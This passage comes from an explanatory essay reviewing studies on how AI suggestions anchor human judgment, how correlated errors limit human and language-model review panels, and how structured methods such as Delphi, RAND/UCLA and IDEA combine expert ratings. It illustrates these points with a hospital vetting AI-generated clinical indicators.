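In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts identified the topics in a set of interviews about AI policy in India. Two started with 22 topics suggested by GPT-4, mostly grouped or deleted those rather than adding their own, and agreed on 12. The other two started without a list and produced 27, many of them specific to the interviews. All four then combined their work into a list of 20 topics. Five of these, including civil society advocacy and policing, were missing entirely from GPT-4's list. A longer list isn't necessarily better, and each group had only two people. Still, if all four experts had started from GPT-4's list, those five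 topics might never have come up.

*Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a warning could prevent this. Six analysts read school improvement plans, in which head teachers in Missouri set out their goals for the year and how they would measure progress. The analysts first agreed on 13 topics, such as attendance and professional development, then marked which ones appeared in each section of 12 new plans. They worked on some plans unaided, some with an AI's suggestions, and some with the suggestions and an instruction to be sceptical of them because of anchoring (the "de-anchoring" condition).

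The analysts agreed with the AI 55% of the time when they worked unaided, 73% when they saw its suggestions, and 71% when they also had the warning. The warning seems to have made almost no difference.

But the study gives only weak evidence that warnings fail. The analysts all worked through the conditions in the same order, with the warning last, so they were already used to the suggestions when they were told to be careful. There was also no independent answer key, and some of the extra agreement may have come from the AI pointing out topics that the analysts would otherwise have missed.

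Akter and colleagues also found no significant difference between conditions in how often the analysts marked each topic, but the AI could still have influenced them. An analyst could mark "attendance" equally often with and without the AI, but in different places, and so agree with the AI more. With only six analysts, the study could also have missed moderate differences.

The suggestions also raised agreement between analysts from 0.57 to 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But people who follow the same source will agree with one another whether or not the source is right, so closer agreement doesn't show that the hospital's panel has improved.

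### Writing the criteria before the machine applies them

In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), Dietz argues that having people label everything without help, the obvious way to avoid any anchoring by machine answers, also fails. She examines how to evaluate the long answers that AI systems write to complex questions. Giving such an answer a single score is difficult, and reviewers have little to guide them. They get tired, overlook details and change their standards as they go along, and nobody can tell afterwards what a given score meant.

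The hospital's clinicians would have the same trouble with a 1-to-9 scale whose points aren't defined. One might give a 9 to any indicator with a strong correlation, while another might reserve it for indicators that would change how they treat a patient. Hiding the generator's score would not fix this.

Dietz proposes that people decide what matters and the AI looks for it. In her prototype, an expert reads a few anonymous answers in random order and highlights or notes the important information. The AI turns each highlight or note into a clearly worded question, which the expert can edit. The expert also decides whether a good answer must contain that information, should contain it or should avoid it. Before settling on a question, the expert can see which answers the AI would match to it and how strongly. The AI then checks every answer against the finished list of questions.

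Suppose the hospital's clinicians wrote their criteria before seeing any scores. One criterion might be that an indicator must not depend on staff already suspecting that a patient is getting worse. An AI system could check all 200 candidates against this criterion and pick out the lactate tests, along with any similar indicators that a tired reader might have missed.

This works only if somebody thinks of the rule. If none of the nine clinicians knows that ordering a test can reveal a doctor's suspicion, the criteria will have the same gap as the ratings. The AI may also make mistakes when it applies the criteria. Dietz's experts read machine-written answers before they write their criteria, which she recognises as a possible source of bias. She describes a working tool but reports no trial of whether it improves people's judgments.

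### Combining separate judgments

People who judge first must still decide whether to change their minds once they see the AI's answer. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues examine the hybrid confirmation tree, a procedure that removes this decision. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person judges the case and settles it.

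The researchers compared the tree with ordinary AI advice in ten existing datasets of over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Dermatologists had judged skin lesions, and endoscopists had classified growths seen during colonoscopies. People without special training had looked for deepfake videos, false headlines and fake hotel reviews, judged whether other reviews were positive or negative, and predicted whether offenders would be arrested again.

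The tree was more accurate than AI advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The tree needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. For the hospital's 200 candidates, that would mean 44 to 98 second opinions for each first reviewer.

Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure using judgments that people had already made without AI. They formed every possible pair of first reviewer and tiebreaker and worked out which decision the tree would have produced. They did not run it with live reviewers, who might behave differently. Tiebreakers might take more care if they know that a colleague and a machine have disagreed, and first reviewers might take less if they expect somebody else to settle the hard cases.

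The comparison also favours the tree because up to half of its decisions draw on two people, while each person with AI advice decides alone. Some of the 4.45 points may come from this extra human work. A fairer test of separate judgments would give the advised person a second opinion as well.

It also matters who breaks the ties. Berger and colleagues took five studies in which the same people had judged cases with and without AI, and divided those people into low, middle and high performers. With a high performer as the tiebreaker, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points for low performers and 5.6 points for high performers. With a low performer as the tiebreaker, it did slightly worse than AI advice for all three groups. A hospital with one clinician who understands how patient records are created would do well to reserve that person for the disputed candidates.

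A second paper by largely the same team, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), shows mathematically that the benefit shrinks when the person and the machine tend to make the same mistakes. If the generator's answer and the first clinician's answer both favor the lactate indicator, it never reaches the tiebreaker.

### More accurate overall, but worse at catching machine errors

The tree's advantage came entirely from cases in which the machine was right. When people with AI advice disagreed with a correct AI answer, they adopted it only 34% of the time, while tiebreakers, who judged the case afresh, chose it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people did better, rejecting its answer in 80% of disagreements, compared with 47% for tiebreakers.

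In the ten datasets, the AI disagreed with a person and was right in about 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13%. Per 1,000 cases, these rates give the following results:

| When person and AI disagree | Cases per 1,000 | Right in the end, with AI advice | Right in the end, with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 210 | 71 | 149 |
| The AI is wrong | 130 | 104 | 61 |
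| Total | 340 | 175 | 210 |

The tree shows 78 more cases judged correctly when the AI is right and 43 fewer when it is wrong, a net gain of 35 per 1,000 cases, or 3.5 points. This is slightly below the reported 4.45 points because the rates are rounded averages from separate statistical models.

The figure of 80% makes advised people look more vigilant than they were. The tasks had two possible answers, so anyone who disagreed with a wrong AI already had the right answer and only had to keep it, whereas a tiebreaker had to find it from scratch. Advised people also kept their own answer in 66% of the cases where the AI was right. They were stubborn and not very good at telling good advice from bad. They accepted 34% of correct advice and 20% of incorrect advice, which gives a signal-detection sensitivity of only about 0.43.

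These rates are less certain than they look. Four of the ten datasets had no record of people's initial judgments, so Berger and colleagues estimated how often people took advice by comparing those who saw it with a separate group who didn't. Where the comparison made no sense, such as when everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI, they counted uptake as zero, which could understate how often people took advice.

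When the AI was wrong, people who decided alone without seeing its answer were the most accurate. They scored about 17 points higher than the tree and 5 points higher than people with advice. The tree keeps the machine from influencing people while they judge, but it also counts the machine's answer as a vote, so a wrong answer from the machine can still become the final decision.

How much this matters depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. At the rates in the table, the tree does more good than harm if the two kinds are equally harmful. Ordinary advice is better if accepting a wrong machine answer does more than about 1.8 times (78/43) as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

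A further problem for the hospital is that its generator proposed all 200 candidates, which in effect counts as a vote to approve each one. Deciding alone, clinician A from the earlier example would make 44 mistakes by approving 12 flawed candidates and rejecting 32 sound ones. Under the tree, A's 60 flags count as disagreements with the generator and go to a second clinician. If that clinician is as skilled as A and errs independently, they would confirm about 20 of the 28 correct flags and 6 of the 32 mistaken ones. The hospital would then make about 27 mistakes instead of 44, but it would approve about 20 flawed candidates instead of 12.

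The hospital could instead have the second clinician check the 140 candidates that A approved, and let either clinician reject a candidate. They would then approve only about 4 flawed candidates but reject about 58 sound ones. The same two clinicians can produce a cautious review or a permissive one, depending on which of A's decisions the second one checks.

The tree might be more useful if a separate AI system judged each candidate instead of endorsing them all. But that system would need to differ from the generator. Dietz warns that an AI judge with the same biases or training data as the system it is judging may reward answers that merely sound like its own.

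### What explanations add

Many AI systems give reasons for their answers, which are meant to help people tell which answers to trust. Four of the ten datasets included AI advice with explanations. There were 16 versions of this advice, with another 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. Some explanations highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. Others showed similar examples, or marked the parts of a skin lesion that had led to a diagnosis.

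The tree was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. Sending disagreements to another person is of little use when that person does hardly better than guessing.

These comparisons set explained advice against a different procedure, so they don't isolate what the explanations added. The skin cancer study comes closer, because its 116 clinicians diagnosed the same lesions three times, first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and an explanation. According to Berger and colleagues, the explanation brought no improvement over the diagnosis alone. Practice should have helped the clinicians by the third round, so the lack of improvement is stronger evidence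 that the explanation didn't help. The researchers also didn't find that explanations consistently helped people in the four datasets tell correct advice from incorrect.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) offers a reason, arguing that an explanation helps people make better decisions only when it lets them check whether the answer is right. Highlighting the words that led an AI to call a hotel review fake shows how it reached its answer, but the reader still can't tell whether the reviewer ever stayed at the hotel.

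The generator could explain the lactate indicator accurately and still leave out that doctors ordered the tests because they were already worried. It might write, for example, that raised lactate often accompanies serious illness and that patients with more overnight tests were more likely to deteriorate. A clinician would learn more from a timeline showing how often a nurse or doctor had recorded a concern before the test. The generator's explanation could even make clinicians less likely to object, as supporting citations seem to have done with the 46 physicians.

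Explanations may work better if people have to do something with them. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and others on predicting diabetes, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate. The hospital could similarly ask each clinician to rate a candidate from its definition alone, then show the rationale and ask what would have to be true for it to be misleading. If the hospital saved clinicians' ratings from before and after seeing the rationale, it could also calculate each clinician's weight of advice and check whether the rationale had moved them towards the sound candidates or the flawed ones.

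## Do more reviewers make the review safer?

A panel is more reliable than one reviewer if its members are usually right and make their mistakes on different candidates. If they make the same mistakes, extra reviewers add little, and a unanimous vote may only mean that nobody could see the flaw. Researchers have found that language models share many of their errors. People seem to share fewer, but the evidence for this is more limited.

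### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for large panels comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher who published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that every member has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the members are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1. For an odd number n of members who are each right with probability p,

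P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from n.

The hospital's median rule works as a majority vote. Suppose all nine reviewers had clinician A's catch rate of 70% and erred independently. The majority would flag about 90% of the flawed candidates, or 36 of the 40, while A alone catches 28. If they also had A's false alarm rate of 20%, the majority would wrongly flag about 3 of the 160 sound candidates, compared with A's 32.

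The panel catches more flaws than a single reviewer, though, only if its members catch more than half of the flaws on their own. Clinician B judges 84% of the 200 candidates correctly but catches only 40% of the flaws. A panel of nine independent clinicians like B would make fewer mistakes in total, about 29 instead of 32, because its false alarms would almost vanish. But it would catch only about 11 flaws, while B alone catches 16. Since reviewers need stronger evidence to flag a candidate when flaws are rare, a hospital with a good generator could easily end up with a panel of clinicians like B.

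### Flaws that nobody can see

Now suppose that 8 of the 40 flaws are ones that no clinician can recognise, and that each clinician catches 87.5% of the other 32. Each clinician still catches 70% of all the flaws (0.8 × 0.875). The majority catches nearly all of the 32 but none of the 8, so the panel catches about 80% of the flaws instead of 90%. Even a panel of 900 could not catch more than 80%.

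Having the clinicians vote in secret would not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret voting stops votes from influencing one another, but that they can still have common causes, such as the same evidence, the same training in concepts and methods, or the same noisy room. If shared evidence misleads one voter, it will probably mislead the others.

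Considering misleading cases separately would not make the theorem apply. The clinicians' errors in those cases might well be independent, but most of the clinicians would be wrong, and the theorem assumes that they are usually right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version that allows for such cases. In it, larger groups are still more accurate than smaller ones, but even a huge group makes mistakes. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the facts point voters towards the truth, plus half the share in which the facts point neither way.

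Larger groups are better in this version only under a further assumption. A voter's chance of being right must be 60% at least as often as it is 40%, and the same must hold for every other pair of chances equally far above and below 50%. Without this assumption, a larger panel can be worse. Suppose 24 of the hospital's flaws are easy, with a catch rate of 90%, and 16 are hard, with a catch rate of 40%. Each clinician again catches 28 of the 40. Nine of them voting together also catch about 28, because they gain on the easy flaws and lose on the hard ones. A very large panel would catch the 24 easy flaws and almost none of the hard ones, so it would do worse than a single clinician.

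### The effective number of reviewers

One way to measure shared error is to ask how many independent reviewers would give an average as precise as the actual panel's. Suppose each of n reviewers makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

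variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent reviewers has a variance of σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This m is the effective number of reviewers. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 3 reviewers | 9 reviewers | 100 reviewers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
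| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.5, nine reviewers count as 1.8, and even 100 count as slightly less than two.

In the example with eight hidden flaws, two clinicians both miss a flaw 21% of the time, compared with 9% if they missed flaws independently. The correlation between their misses on the flawed candidates is 0.58, so the nine clinicians are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

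The effective number describes the precision of an average but does not determine how many flaws a majority catches. In the example with easy and hard flaws, the correlation is only 0.29 and the nine clinicians have an effective number of 2.7. Yet they catch 28 flaws, fewer than the 32 caught by the panel with an effective number of 1.6. The hospital would also need to know whether most of its clinicians miss some of the same flaws.

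*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites earlier research that typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters. Nine such forecasters would count as 2.6 to 5 independent ones. The errors of the hospital's clinicians could be more strongly correlated, because the clinicians all read descriptions from the same generator.

### How people come to share mistakes

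If the generator's rationale for the lactate indicator leaves out why doctors order the test, all nine clinicians read the same incomplete rationale. A displayed score has a similar effect because anchoring pulls their ratings in the same direction, so errors that might have cancelled out add up instead.

Reviewers with similar training can also make the same errors. If all nine clinicians are ward doctors, replacing one with a records analyst would add the knowledge they lack, but under the median rule the lactate indicator would still pass by eight votes to one.

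Clinicians may also influence one another. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) had 144 people answer factual questions, then let them reconsider after seeing either the average of other people's answers or all of those answers. They concluded that even mild social influence can undermine the advantage of combining many judgments. People who see others' estimates typically move towards the more common values, according to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, so a group can appear to agree on a value that is far from the truth.

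Suppose each of the hospital's clinicians sees the panel's average rating and moves their own rating halfway towards it. The average stays the same and the spread halves, so the panel looks twice as consistent, although nobody has learned anything new about the candidate.

Individuals can still benefit from seeing other people's answers. In one experiment in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds. The median individual error, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after they saw the group's answers, and then to 9.8 in the third round. Someone whose first guess is far off gains by moving towards the middle of the group's answers, even if that middle doesn't get more accurate.

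Other researchers dispute that social influence generally makes groups less accurate. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) calls the result from Lorenz and colleagues surprising, because a 2005 study by Rowe, Wright and McColl had found that feedback in the form of statistics or arguments improved accuracy. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total. They found that the effect depends on how people's first estimates are distributed and on how far a few central people dominate the network. Influence can therefore help or harm accuracy, and a hospital that shows everyone the senior consultant's score is relying on the consultant being right.

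### Voting in turn

The order of voting can matter too. Suppose the nine clinicians announce their verdicts one at a time, each clinician's private impression is right 70% of the time, and the candidate is as likely to be flawed as sound. It is in fact flawed, but the first two clinicians misjudge it and approve. The third suspects a flaw. But if the first two votes reflect honest impressions, the third has two impressions in favour and one against, which makes the candidate 70% likely to be sound, and so votes to approve. The fourth learns nothing from that vote and, like everyone after, has the same reason to approve even if they suspect a flaw. Economists call this an information cascade.

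The first two clinicians will both be wrong 9% of the time, and in those cases all nine will be wrong. If the nine voted separately, they would all be wrong about twice in 100,000 cases. If clinicians follow their own impression whenever the evidence is tied, the majority is right 84% of the time, compared with 90% for separate votes, and adding more clinicians hardly raises the 84%.

This calculation assumes that people weigh each other's votes perfectly. In experiments with advisers, people usually give advice less weight than they should, so real cascades would probably take longer to start. But people also follow others for reasons unrelated to evidence. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes following the crowd because you think it knows more from following it because disagreeing is uncomfortable. A junior doctor who speaks after eight senior colleagues might follow them for both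 reasons.

### Panels of language models

A hospital might try to avoid these problems by having several AI systems check each candidate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how independent such a panel would be, using nine language models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In the main test, the models decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

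The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% by majority vote, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others. On two other sets of 1,000 items, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but identifying the best model requires knowing the right answers.

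Choosing models from different developers helped very little. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, compared with about 0.44 for models from the same developer, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and one whose members erred independently. The exception was an unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority vote on another.

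Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.7. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Kohli notes that newer ones may be less alike.

*SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar result when language models checked product labels for online shops. Its 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel with a low effective number of judges can be worth using. The choice of developer mattered more than in Kohli's study, with an average correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them.

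Spiro found a much higher correlation in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of a "yes" on 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula above, the three models count as 1.2 independent models, although Spiro gives a figure of about 1.3.

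The 0.77 partly reflects Spiro's measure of error, the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they reached that answer for unrelated reasons. The figure therefore combines shared bias with uncertainty that any forecaster might have had.

| Panel | Size | Average correlation | Effective number |
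|---|---|---|---|
| Language models comparing sentences (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Language models checking product labels (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Language models forecasting events (Spiro) | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| People comparing sentences (Kohli's estimate) | 10 | 0.08 | 5.8 |

The last row, where people appear much more independent than models, has the weakest figure in the table. Kohli drew ten labels at random from the hundred for each sentence pair instead of following the same ten people across items, and the correlation of 0.08 is inferred from the effective number. Kohli also treated the answer most of those hundred people gave as correct. If most of them made the same mistake, the method would count it as the truth, so it can't detect the kind of shared error that would let the lactate indicator through.

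### When agreement is a warning sign

Reviewers may agree because they all made the same mistake, rather than because each found the right answer. All nine of Kohli's models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If the models' errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Human labelling studies show a similar problem with agreement, although they offer less direct evidence of shared error. For example, the analysts who read school improvement plans agreed more closely once they all saw the same AI's suggestions. Agreement thresholds can also give false reassurance, because the 6% chance that a test item gets at least six of seven approvals by luck assumes that each rater decides independently, as if by a separate coin toss. If a single toss decided all seven votes, the chance would be 50%.

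Unanimous approval can even be a bad sign. Suppose the hospital's eight hidden flaws all make a candidate look excellent, as the lactate indicator's flaw does, so no clinician flags any of the eight. Clinicians who have A's false alarm rate and err independently on the sound candidates will unanimously approve about 21 of those 160, along with all eight candidates with hidden flaws. More than a quarter of the unanimously approved candidates are then flawed, compared with a fifth of the original list. The candidates that pass with at least one objection are nearly all sound, because no clinician objects to the ones with hidden flaws.

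The hospital could check whether its clinicians agree suspiciously often. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that independent reviewers who sometimes err should often disagree. Nine independent clinicians with the same catch and false alarm rates as A would be unanimous on only about 23 of the 200 candidates. If the real panel were unanimous on 120, shared errors would be one possible explanation.

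Reviewers may also agree because many candidates were easy to judge. Sasahara and colleagues therefore say that one must allow for difficulty and for differences in reviewers' accuracy before treating a lack of dissent as evidence of dependence. Their results come from mathematics and simulations of AI advisers, though the same reasoning applies to people. They have not yet shown how to work out from a lack of dissent how strong the dependence is.

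### Do the models' errors spread to people?

If reviewers consult AI systems that make the same errors, the reviewers might start making those errors too. Spiro looked for this among human forecasters on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the last community forecast before November 2022 with the first one after the start of February 2023.

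The community's forecasts had moved towards those of the language models (r = 0.20, p = 0.007). But people and models might both move towards the truth as evidence accumulates, so Spiro controlled for the eventual outcome. The remaining effect was small and not statistically significant (β = 0.023, p = 0.36). If that estimate were accurate, a model forecast 10 percentage points above the community's would have raised the community forecast by about a quarter of a point.

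This is weak evidence that the models had no influence. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would detect it only about 23% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, which includes effects three times as large as the estimate. The second forecast came only a few months after ChatGPT's launch, when many forecasters may not have been using it. The forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models, so they had less reason to defer to the models than a clinician rating an unfamiliar indicator might have.

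People and models can also share errors without any contact. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters overestimated the chance of a "yes" more in some subject areas than in others, and the pattern across five areas resembled the models' (r = 0.87, p = 0.053). Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. Five areas are too few to establish this, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions, although the change was not statistically significant either. If Spiro is right, the generator and the clinicians might overlook the same problem with lactate tests because they learned from the same medical literature.

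### People who get advice from several AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested what happens when a person sees the verdicts of several AIs. In their main experiment, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions about either income, reoffending or whether someone would want a second date. They made a first guess, saw advice from one, three or five AIs with explanations, and then gave a final answer. The advisers were simple decision trees, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words.

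In two of the three tasks, three AIs helped more than one AI did. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. The difference on the reoffending task was not significant. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

People were much more likely to change their answers when the AIs agreed. In the income task, people who saw three AIs and had disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 84% of the time when the AIs were unanimous and 44% of the time when one dissented. When the person had been right and the majority was wrong, people kept their correct answer 21% of the time if the AIs were unanimous and 60% of the time if they were split. People also accepted correct advice more often when the AIs were unanimous, 90% of the time compared with 46%.

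With five AIs, a single dissenter reduced switching from 67% to 38% in the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% in the dating task. But when the AIs split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy, and people became less confident in two of the three tasks.

Tsuchiya and Baba did not control which cases the AIs agreed on, so the unanimous cases may have been easier, and following a unanimous panel was often right. However, some participants reported feeling pressure from the majority, which suggests that they were responding to more than the number of AIs that agreed. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, which Tsuchiya and Baba also describe, people went along with a group's plainly wrong answer in 37% of trials on average.

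A clinician with a vague doubt about the lactate indicator might therefore dismiss that doubt after seeing three AI systems approve the candidate. If those systems were as correlated as Spiro's models, their three approvals would provide little more evidence than one.

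## How should a panel's ratings be collected and combined?

Reviewers should rate alone, discuss the candidates they disagree about, and then rate alone again. Whoever combines the ratings should also record how far apart they were. Delphi, the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's classical model each do some of this, but the evidence that they improve accuracy is stronger for some than for others.

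### Why a median is not enough

The hospital's rule looks only at the middle rating. Suppose three of its nine clinicians know why doctors order lactate tests, and the panel also rates a sound candidate, a rise in breathing rate:

| Candidate | Ratings | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in breathing rate | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Number of lactate tests ordered | 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9, 9 | 7 | 6.2 |

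The hospital keeps both, although three clinicians consider the lactate indicator nearly useless. A rule based on the mean would reject the lactate indicator and hide this disagreement. Its mean rating is 6.2, but a panel that agreed a candidate was mediocre could produce the same mean with seven ratings of 6 and two of 7. The hospital needs to know whether the panel disagreed or found the candidate mediocre, because a disputed candidate deserves another look.

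### Delphi

The American research institute RAND developed Delphi to explore whether experts agreed, and dates it to the late 1940s and early 1950s. The organisers send experts a questionnaire to answer anonymously, tabulate the answers, report them to the group and ask everyone to answer again. They repeat this until opinions converge or the answers stop changing much.

Anonymity lets a junior clinician rate the lactate indicator 2 without publicly contradicting a senior consultant. But the organisers stop when the answers agree or stop changing, and neither proves that the answers are right. The three doubters might see that the median is 7 and move up to 5, while their colleagues, who see only a table of scores, never learn why they objected. The experiments on social influence showed that this kind of feedback can improve or reduce accuracy. The hospital would probably gain more from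 a Delphi round if it circulated the reasons for low scores along with the numbers.

### The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method

In the 1980s, researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) adapted Delphi to judge when a medical procedure does more good than harm. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, describe the steps:

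1. The organisers review the research and write a list of clinical scenarios, usually between 200 and 3,000, that differ in symptoms, medical history and test results.
2. Each panellist rates every scenario at home, from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms).
3. The panel meets for a day or two. Members see their own ratings beside the distribution of everyone's, and a moderator leads a discussion of the disagreements.
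4. The panellists may redefine, split or merge scenarios, which a rating-only panel could not do. They then rate each one again, individually.
5. The organisers class a scenario as appropriate if its median is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. If the panel disagrees, they class it as uncertain whatever the median.

A nine-member panel usually counts as disagreeing when at least three members rate an item from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9. The lactate indicator has three low ratings and six high ones, so it would count as uncertain. The breathing-rate indicator has no low ratings and would pass.

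The outcome depends on the definition. Fitch and colleagues also present a newer formula that works for panels of any size. It takes the range between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings and finds disagreement if that range is wider than

limit = 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance from the middle of the range to 5)

For the lactate indicator, the percentiles are 4.6 and 8.6, so the range is 4.0 wide and centered on 6.6. That width is below the limit of 2.35 + 1.5 × 1.6 = 4.75, so the panel does not disagree under the newer formula. Fitch and colleagues prefer this formula partly because they doubt that a panel really disagrees when most of its ratings are at one end of the scale. That may be reasonable for classifying operations, but a hospital that worries most about missed flaws should keep the older rule, under which three strong objections are enough to hold up a candidate.

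Some evidence suggests that these panels' ratings are accurate. In 1984, a panel rated the uses of carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a neck artery, when only one randomised trial of it existed. Six more trials over the next 14 years confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 scenarios, which covered about 30% of the operations surgeons actually performed, and refuted none. These trials tested the panel's accuracy, but left most of the operations untested. They also don't show whether the second round of rating improved the results, since the first-round medians might have been just as accurate.

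Different panels' ratings agree less when there is little research to draw on. In one study, three randomly assigned panels rated the same scenarios. Their ratings were reasonably consistent for procedures that restore blood flow to the heart, but not for hysterectomy, where the evidence was weaker. A newly invented indicator is probably more like the hysterectomy scenarios, because nobody has studied it yet.

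A panel's membership also affects its ratings. Doctors who perform a procedure rate it more favourably than other doctors do, and panels drawn from a single specialty approve more scenarios than mixed panels do. For the same reason, the hospital should not fill its panel with people who helped build the generator or who plan to use its indicators in their own research.

### What a dissenting score should trigger

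A RAND/UCLA moderator first checks whether panellists are rating the same thing. Two doctors may disagree about "mild angina" because each has a different kind of patient in mind, and splitting the scenario in two may resolve the disagreement. If one panellist's rating is far from the rest, the moderator asks an open question, such as how one should approach a patient like this, without revealing who gave the rating. The panellist may then notice a mistake or may stand by the rating.

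The hospital could count flags to decide which candidates to discuss. Nine independent clinicians like A would approve about 4 of the 40 flawed candidates by majority vote. Nearly all of those 4 would have three or four flags, as would about 39 of the sound candidates that the panel approves. Discussing these 43 or so candidates would therefore cover almost every flaw that the vote let through. If the hospital also discussed the roughly 97 approved candidates with one or two flags, it would expect to find less than one more flaw.

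However, a second review can also make a panel more lenient. A Spanish RAND/UCLA panel met again to reconsider 90 apparently inconsistent verdicts out of about 2,000. Most were borderline cases in which one or two people could have changed the result, and nearly all the panel's changes were towards approval.

Counting flags also fails when only one member can recognise the flaw. If a records analyst on a panel of ward doctors gives the lactate indicator a 2, the score looks the same as a lone false alarm. The hospital can tell the difference only from the reason the analyst gives. Someone with access to the records can test "doctors order this test when they are already worried", but not "I don't find this convincing". A testable objection should put a candidate on hold until someone has checked it, however many colleagues approve.

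If nobody objects, the hospital might appoint a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people came up with more and better ideas when they faced someone who actually held a minority view than when they faced someone playing the part. They didn't measure how many flaws either kind of dissenter would catch. But an appointed advocate who knows nothing about hospital records is unlikely to ask why staff ordered the lactate tests, so the hospital would do better to recruit someone with different knowledge than to assign the role to a ward doctor.

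### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) asks experts for quantities or probabilities, which, unlike a rating of 7, can be checked against the facts. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains how to run it.

The hospital might ask: "Of every 100 alarms this indicator would raise before any staff member has recorded a concern, how many would be for patients who get worse within a day?" In the investigation stage, each clinician privately gives the lowest plausible number, the highest plausible number and a best guess, in that order, and then says how likely the true number is to lie between the two extremes. Starting with the extremes encourages people to consider how they might be wrong and stops them from anchoring on their best guess.

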